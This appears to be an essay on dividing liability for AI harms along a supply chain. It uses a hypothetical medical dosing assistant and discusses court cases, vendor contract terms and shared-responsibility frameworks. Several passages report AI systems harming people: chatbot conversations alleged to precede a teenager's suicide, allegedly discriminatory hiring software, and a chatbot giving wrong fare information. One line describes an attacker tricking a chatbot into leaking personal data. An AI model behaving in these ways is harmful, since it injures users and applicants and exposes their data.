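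These percentages do not always limit how much the patient can collect from each party. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole award from any liable party, which must then seek contributions from the rest. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The difference matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose the fine-tuner is bankrupt and uninsured, and the $600,000 consists of $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $200,000 for pain and suffering.

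| Rule in a negligence case | What the patient can collect |
|---|---|
| Traditional joint and several liability | $600,000 |
| California: joint liability for financial losses, separate shares for pain and suffering | $500,000 |
| Texas: generally, only a party more than 50% at fault can owe the whole award | $300,000 |
| Florida: generally, each party owes only its own share | $300,000 |

In California, the patient can collect all $400,000 of the financial losses from either the hospital or the data provider. For pain and suffering, the hospital owes $60,000 and the data provider $40,000, and the patient cannot recover the fine-tuner's $100,000 share. Under the traditional rule, the two solvent parties cover the full $600,000. If they divide the fine-tuner's $300,000 share in proportion to their own fault, the hospital pays $360,000 in total and the data provider $240,000.

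Joint liability can be harsh on a party that did little wrong but has money, while several liability is harsh on the patient, who did nothing wrong and had no say in who built the assistant. Several liability also rewards defendants for blaming someone who isn't in court. Florida juries can assign fault to a company that the patient has not sued, so the hospital could reduce what it owes by blaming a data provider that has closed down or is beyond the court's reach. A long AI supply chain will often include such a company.

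### Components and raw materials

American courts have long had to decide when the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely followed summary of the law, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product defective. A supplier of a sound part is normally not liable just because it knew how the customer would use the part.

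Without this rule, a firm that sells a general material would have to become an expert on everything its customers make. DuPont supplied Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, and many of the implants failed. Courts generally refused to hold DuPont liable, because Teflon was suitable for many other purposes and the implant maker had chosen this one. DuPont still spent a great deal defending the lawsuits, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of materials for medical implants.

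*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies this doctrine to AI, where the parts can include models and pre-labelled data. It recommends considering each party's expertise, what it should have foreseen, how far it took part in the harmful outcome, where the system was used, and when safety measures would have been most efficient. These factors favour the dosing developer, which sold a sound general model and had no part in the medical version, but count against a developer that helped a hospital build the assistant.

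Mislabelled records are more like contaminated raw material, which can be defective in itself. But the patient might first have to persuade a court that data is a product. American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, since pilots use them much like instruments. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide the same way, after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. Records that a machine turns directly into doses seem closer to the charts. The patient could also avoid the question by proving that the data provider was negligent.

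### Google's part in Garcia

The component doctrine was important in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing to the service.

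In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character.AI could be a product for claims about its design. She also accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, relying on the allegation that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the service. A claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing also survived. Hilbert observes that Google remained a defendant even though it was not directly involved in deployment.

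The judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so she did not find that Google had done any of this. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case, along with several similar ones, on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided how much of the harm each company was responsible for. The ruling still helps other claimants because it shows that a supplier of underlying technology may have to defend itself in court if it helped build the product. It helps much less against a developer that only sold general access to a model.

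### Workday as its customers' agent

Mobley v. Workday concerns a vendor that took part in its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

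Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had handed it part of their traditional job of choosing and rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which only carries out instructions. Under her reasoning, employers can't weaken the law by outsourcing hiring decisions to a company it wouldn't otherwise cover.

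Hilbert wrongly describes the hiring company as "held liable as a principal". The court treated Workday as a possible agent and had not found it liable. Blycha and colleagues more accurately describe the decision as allowing a claim. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action open to rejected applicants aged 40 or over, but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

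Because the case depends on the wording of discrimination laws, it would not make the dosing fine-tuner the hospital's agent. But the distinction it draws is sensible. A vendor whose software makes recommendations contributes more to the outcome than one whose software only stores records, even if a customer's employee makes the final decision.

### When nobody can prove the shares

A court can divide an award between the hospital and the fine-tuner because investigators know what each did wrong. Hilbert suggests several models for cases where that is impossible, starting with Superfund, the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste. This law can make site owners, waste producers and transport companies pay even if they were careful and acted legally at the time.

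When contamination can't be divided, each polluter can owe the whole clean-up cost, and a company that wants to pay less must prove there is a reasonable way to divide it. This is harsher than Hilbert's description, in which each polluter is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. Two railway companies proved that the cost could be divided in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2009. They owned 19% of the land, had leased it out for 45% of the relevant period, and two chemicals found there accounted for about 66% of the contamination needing clean-up. The trial judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6%, added half as much again to allow for errors, and made the railways pay 9% of the cost.

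Applied to AI, this rule would encourage companies to keep records, since a company without them could not prove its share was small. But a model has no equivalent of land area, so even an honest supplier might fail to prove its share. A small data provider could then have to pay for an entire injury. Big companies might also spend years suing each other and everyone who supplied them. The Supreme Court did refuse to extend liability to Shell, which had sold chemicals to the site's operator knowing that some would spill on delivery. The court held that this did not amount to arranging for their disposal. A developer that knows some customers will misuse its model could make a similar argument.

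The US vaccine injury fund compensates patients without dividing the bill between manufacturers in each case. Its money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. If a patient's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Patients can also try to prove that a vaccine caused an injury that is not listed. According to Hilbert, about 60% of awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine was responsible.

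A fund could compensate people injured by AI without years of argument about who was responsible. If one AI-recommended dose in 100,000 causes an injury costing $600,000, a levy of $6 a dose would cover the compensation. But a flat levy removes much of the reward for safety, because a careful fine-tuner whose product injured one patient in a million would also pay $6 a dose, although its fair contribution would be 60 cents. The vaccine fund can use a flat rate partly because regulators check vaccines closely before anyone uses them.

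It would also be hard to write a table of AI injuries. Vaccines have a limited set of known side effects, whereas AI systems can cause anything from an overdose to a wrongful arrest. A fund might work for one narrow use, such as medical dosing, where experts could list typical errors and injuries. It would need higher levies for companies with worse records and a right to recover money from those that were reckless. The vaccine programme offers quick payment, but it caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 and generally requires patients to apply there before they can sue a manufacturer.

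Nuclear power offers a middle course, in which each American reactor operator carries its own insurance and all operators contribute to a common pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. Pooling is easier in an industry with fewer than a hundred licensed reactors than in one where anybody can download a model and start a company. Hilbert regards pooled funds as a complement to liability based on fault. That seems right, since a fund can pay patients while lawsuits against careless companies keep pressure on them.

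### The wrong dose in Germany

Suppose a German hospital buys the dosing assistant in 2027 and the patient's losses come to €600,000. The patient's health insurer will probably pay for treatment first and take over that part of the claim. For the rest, the obvious defendant is the fine-tuner. Because it manufactured the assistant, it can owe the full amount even if it convinces the court that skipping the test was reasonable.

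The patient could show that the assistant recommended 2.2 times the standard dose and ask the court to order disclosure of the test records. An overdose typically causes the kind of injury the patient suffered, so the court could presume the causal link. The fine-tuner could not reduce the award by arguing that there was no pharmacist.

The patient could also sue the hospital, but would have to prove that it breached its duties under ordinary German medical law. The hospital, as the provider of treatment, would normally be responsible for the doctor's carelessness. If both the hospital and the fine-tuner were liable, the patient could collect the full damages from either, but only once.

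The model developer could be liable for a defective component, but in this case its general model worked properly. Hacker and Holweg take a similar view of risks that arise only from how a customer uses a model, unless the developer fails to give adequate instructions or warnings. If the court treated the data provider's records as a component, the provider might owe the patient the full amount.

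If the fine-tuner paid first, it could seek money from the others. Under the percentages from the American example, it would recover €180,000 from the hospital and €120,000 from the data provider, and bear the remaining €300,000 itself. The European directive does not set these percentages. German courts divide liability mainly by how far each party caused the harm, and may also consider fault. A party's share of causation can differ from its share of fault, so the data provider might pay more than 20%.

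### The wrong dose in California

In California, the patient would probably sue the hospital and the fine-tuner together. The hospital is liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and sometimes for that of independent doctors whom patients reasonably believe to be its staff. The fine-tuner would face claims for negligence and perhaps for a defective product. It might argue, as drug manufacturers often do, that it needed to warn only the doctor. But a general warning would not excuse its failure to test the doses.

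Federal law would also bar many of the patient's state-law claims if the assistant were a medical device that had gone through the most demanding form of federal approval. Most devices reach the market by less demanding routes, which usually do not bar such claims.

American rules on disclosing evidence before trial would give the patient access to many of the companies' documents, but the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect without the European presumptions. Hilbert recommends a similar presumption for American cases, which would make companies show they took adequate care when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. This seems fair when the company has all the evidence, as long as it can escape liability by producing good test results.

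The table compares the two cases, assuming that courts accept the same percentages of fault.

| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Likely first payer | Fine-tuner, without proof of fault | Hospital or fine-tuner, whichever has the money or insurance |
| What a liable party can owe the patient | All €600,000 | All $400,000 of financial losses, plus its own share of the $200,000 for pain and suffering |
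| Model developer | Not liable, because its model was not defective | Probably not liable, because it did not help to build the assistant |
| Data provider | Uncertain, because its records may not be a product | Liable if negligent; product liability is uncertain |
| If the fine-tuner pays more than its share | It can recover from the hospital and any other liable company | It can generally recover from others at fault |
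| If the fine-tuner is bankrupt | The hospital can owe everything if it was negligent | The patient loses $100,000 |

The doctor would probably pay little in either country if the hospital's insurance covered the claim, but the hospital might still blame the doctor at a disciplinary hearing. These rules also don't guarantee that the hospital can get its money back. If it pays the whole bill in Germany and the fine-tuner has gone out of business, the hospital bears most of the fine-tuner's €300,000.

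## Agreeing the division before the work starts

A hospital can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who will test the assistant, who must carry insurance and who will answer questions after an injury. But companies that build on a leading AI model rarely negotiate with its developer. They usually accept standard terms, which make the customer responsible for most of the checking.

### What customers agree to

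Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, make it the "Customer's responsibility to evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case". The customer must also warn its own users to check factual claims. The agreement OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add that customers should not expect its services to be suitable for "diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The disclaimer is understandable, because OpenAI can't know what its customers will build. It is harder to reconcile with selling a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must always verify the information it provides and must not rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient.

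Both companies promise an indemnity, which covers customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as a novelist's complaint that the model copied a book. It doesn't cover an injured patient's claim. Google Cloud offers similar cover to customers that follow responsible AI practices.

OpenAI's cover for outputs has six exceptions. One applies if the customer used the output in combination with another company's products, and most commercial software involves such a combination. Anthropic's equivalent exception is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

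The table compares the main terms, using the May 2025 agreement for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks outputs | Customer | Customer |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property, with exceptions | Intellectual property, with exceptions |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those related to data it supplied or to prohibited uses |
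| Most that either normally owes the other | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Exceptions to that limit | Gross negligence, deliberate misconduct, indemnities and unpaid bills | Indemnities |

According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, a version of OpenAI's agreement dated 1 January 2026 kept the 12-month limit.

Suppose the dosing fine-tuner pays a developer $5,000 a month, and this time a fault in the general model injures the patient. If the fine-tuner pays the patient $600,000, it can normally recover at most $60,000 of that from the developer under the contract. It might recover nothing, because both contracts also exclude most indirect losses.

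If the patient sued OpenAI instead, the claim would relate to the fine-tuner's application, so OpenAI could ask the fine-tuner to cover it, and the limit would not apply. The patient signed neither contract, so neither limit reduces what the patient can claim.

A developer that earns $60,000 a year from a customer can't reasonably insure everything the customer sells, so some limit on its liability makes sense. But the fine-tuner is left responsible for the assistant's accuracy, the quality of its data and most of the cost of an injury. The hospital has only the rights that the fine-tuner gives it. If the fine-tuner copies the developer's terms, the hospital gets no guarantees about the assistant, and the doctor is told to check every dose.

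Open-model licences usually give customers even less protection. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for the open models it released in 2025, provides the model without a warranty and excludes most liability. A company that passes the model on may offer a guarantee, but only at its own risk. Meta's Llama licences also require users to cover third-party claims against Meta arising from their use of the model.

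Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. These help careful customers, but they also shift responsibility to the customer, because one that ignores a published weakness can't easily complain about it later. OpenAI's agreement promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but that would help a fine-tuner only if the documentation covered the fault.

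### Tables borrowed from cloud computing

Cloud companies have long used "shared responsibility" tables to show which security tasks they perform and which they leave to customers. Microsoft divides AI into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the application and everything beneath it. Customers who build on its Azure service share responsibility for designing, tuning and integrating the model.

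ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, compares the model developer to a car manufacturer, the company selling an application to a dealer, and the user to a driver. Pa holds the driver responsible for any accident they cause. A driver can usually see the road, but a doctor looking at a recommended dose can't see that the assistant learned from mislabelled weights.

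A more detailed table comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) requires "exactly one accountable party per component". In its main example, an attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks, and the platform provider for keeping the damage from spreading. The application developer is accountable for filters and access controls, and the company for deciding what data the chatbot could reach.

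Making one party accountable for each component helps with repairs, because each party knows what it has to fix. But it still leaves four parties accountable for a single leak. The company using the chatbot comes closest to being accountable for the whole incident, because it must keep a plan for responding to incidents.

The framework also makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, even when the application developer carries it out, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms leave the customer responsible for the data it supplies. Part of the conflict may come from CoSAI's definition of a model provider, which includes companies that significantly modify an existing model for distribution. The company that did the dosing fine-tuning might therefore count as the model provider. It and the original developer could then sign the same table, each believing the other was accountable.

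The two approaches differ more clearly over AI agents. CoSAI holds the user or the user's organisation mainly accountable when a person starts each action. As agents become more independent, it shifts accountability to the application developer and then partly to the agent platform's supplier. OpenAI's terms for Dots, its personal agents, make users "responsible for actions [the agents] take" and for overseeing them, however independently the agents work. CoSAI's rule seems better, because people have less chance to prevent a mistake when they approve fewer steps.

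### Engineers who look further down the chain

A table assigning work has little effect if the people named in it think the work belongs to someone else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and related staff in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

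One engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework because others had made it, and he didn't think correcting bias was his job because his demonstration wasn't a finished product. He believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another participant compared his work to making the machines that make pipes, which somebody else might turn into gun barrels.

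Some participants had no time set aside to consider responsibility. Others had to answer questions they knew nothing about. A member of one research team had to explain in a privacy questionnaire how the company secured its storage, which only the IT department knew. Elsewhere, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who regularly talked to customers thought he might have been a better person to do it.

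A student working on cancer detection didn't know how the X-ray machine had gathered the data. Widder and Nafus argue that better documentation would not have solved this, because he lacked the knowledge to interpret it. The dosing fine-tuner could have a similar problem if its engineers received a description of the prescribing records but nobody on the team had worked in a clinic.

One engineer inspected a client's videos of garment workers and worried that the software would punish people for resting during 15-hour shifts. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Other participants took more care when they knew their customers or feared for their company's reputation.

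The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers found participants through contacts, public email addresses and paid recruitment, and only one participant was a woman. It also predates most of today's AI products. But *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already found a similar pattern. A developer of healthcare AI in that study felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, yet the developers interviewed left the main responsibility to users.

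Later work has mostly reviewed existing research. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster identifies supply-chain thinking and a lack of power to act as two of four common barriers. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists organisational boundaries and the shifting of responsibility onto users among the conditions that leave nobody accountable. These reviews suggest that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether engineers who build on today's models still think as Widder and Nafus's participants did.

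### A responsibility statement for the dosing assistant

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from AI: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The developers' standard terms are most specific about compensation. A hospital also needs to know who will stop the assistant from recommending wrong doses and who will correct it. A one-page statement attached to the hospital's contracts could settle both questions.

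*What's my role?* reports a recommendation to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies, so nobody in this statement checks their own work. A real statement would name the people as well as their positions.

| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | Who answers for it | Records | Who must hear of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the general model | Developer | Fine-tuner, with a fixed set of questions | Developer, within its standard terms | Version and known weaknesses | Fine-tuner |
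| Supply prescribing records | Data provider | Fine-tuner, by looking for implausible values | Data provider's quality manager | Sources, units and corrections | Fine-tuner and hospital |
| Train and test the assistant | Fine-tuner's engineers | Hospital pharmacist, using a dosing table | Fine-tuner's technical director | Data, settings and all test results | Hospital |
| Approve it for use, and again after any change | Hospital's medicines committee | Pharmacist from another hospital | Committee's chair | Evidence, decision and date | Fine-tuner and doctors |
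| Prescribe each dose | Doctor | Pharmacist | Hospital's chief pharmacist | Suggested dose, final dose and reason for any difference | Safety officer |
| Watch for repeated errors and switch the assistant off | Hospital's safety officer | Fine-tuner, using monthly figures | Hospital's medical director | Logs and reports of harm | All parties, affected patients and the regulator |

The hospital's medical director is also responsible for the whole result, much like the guarantor of a medical paper. The fine-tuner understands the assistant better, but the director has this role because patients know the hospital and the hospital can switch the assistant off at once.

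To answer for the whole result, the medical director needs a right to the fine-tuner's records within, say, five working days, and the fine-tuner needs the same right from the data provider. The contract can divide the cost separately, so that whoever answers for the whole doesn't have to pay for everything. It can also require the fine-tuner to carry insurance and to deposit its test records with a third party in case it goes bankrupt.

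The entry for testing has to be specific. If the drug with the wrong units makes up 1% of prescriptions, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The pharmacist should therefore test every drug at least once, and several doses of the most dangerous ones.

A list of roles like CRediT would show that the fine-tuner wrote the software and the doctor prescribed the drug, but not that anything was missing. Under this statement, if the fine-tuner skipped its test, the hospital would have no results to check. To remove its pharmacist, the hospital would have to leave a blank in the table and ask the committee to approve the change. Before construction begins, ATLAS institutes agree in writing what each will deliver, which gives them a similar benefit.

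### How the statement can fail

A company may accept a duty it cannot perform. If the statement told the fine-tuner to compare the prescribing records with the clinic's original charts, the check would look stronger, but the clinic would probably refuse to show confidential charts to an outsider. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers may also keep what they know about a system's risks confidential.

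The hospital can check for this problem before launch by asking each party to perform its duty once and produce the record. If a party must request the information from another company that can refuse, the party needs a right of access or a different duty.

Checks can also become a formality. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of correct doses may stop reading them closely. A long run of approvals without any changes is a sign of this. If testing suggests that one recommendation in 100 needs correcting, a careful pharmacist would have less than a 1% chance of finding nothing to change in 500 (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The hospital could also put a few deliberate errors into a practice system and count how many the pharmacist finds.

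Sometimes the stronger party dictates the terms. Anthropic's contract is to be interpreted with "neither party considered the drafter". Courts often read unclear wording against whoever wrote it, so this clause removes an advantage the customer might otherwise have. Anthropic can also change the terms on 30 days' notice, while a customer can't change them without Anthropic's signature.

If the signed contract is identical to the stronger company's standard form, there was probably no bargaining. The developer's entry in the dosing statement shows the problem, because it contains only what the developer offers everybody. The fine-tuner has to make up for that with its own tests.

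Finally, the system may change after everyone has signed. Cobbe and colleagues, according to a review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, treat constant change in the companies and data flows as a defining feature of these supply chains. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduced what the service could do. An update that improved the model overall but changed its answers about one drug might not require notice. Customers who did receive notice had only five business days to decide whether to end the contract.

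The fine-tuner can detect changes to the assistant by asking it the same 200 dosing questions every week and comparing the answers. The hospital can detect them by checking the version number in its logs against the one its committee approved. If the answers or the version numbers differ, the approval no longer covers the assistant that doctors are using.

### What companies should not be able to sign away

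The case for letting companies bargain is that they know their products better than legislators do. A data provider might agree to check units for an extra $1,000, or a hospital might accept a weaker guarantee for a lower price. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is cheap and easy, people will agree on an efficient arrangement no matter who first has the duty under the law. But this works only if everyone affected takes part, and the patient has no say in the contract between the hospital and the fine-tuner.

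Bargaining also works badly between companies of very different sizes. Brown warns that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or ability to deal with every risk, and wants regulators to require companies along the chain to share information. ACT | The App Association, which represents small developers, would assign responsibility according to each party's knowledge and ability to reduce risk. That principle isn't wrong just because ACT's members would benefit from moving duties towards bigger companies.

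In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that small businesses supplying parts for high-risk AI should not be bound by unfair contract terms that another company imposed on them. The final AI Act omits this rule and instead allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms. These may help two companies that want a fair contract, but a company that can dictate its own terms has little reason to use them.

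Courts and tribunals sometimes refuse to let a company make the public responsible for checking its AI's output. In a case that CoSAI cites, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812.02 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

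If compulsory duties expose a developer to unlimited claims, it might refuse to serve hospitals, or charge prices that only the largest suppliers of medical software could pay. It therefore makes sense to let companies negotiate how to divide most tasks and share the cost. European law already prevents them from using a contract to reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured patient.

The parties should not be able to sign away duties to disclose known faults, keep test records and help investigate an injury. These duties protect people outside the contract and are a small burden compared with an injury. A developer that discovers its model confuses kilograms with pounds can warn every fine-tuner by email, whatever their contracts say about liability.
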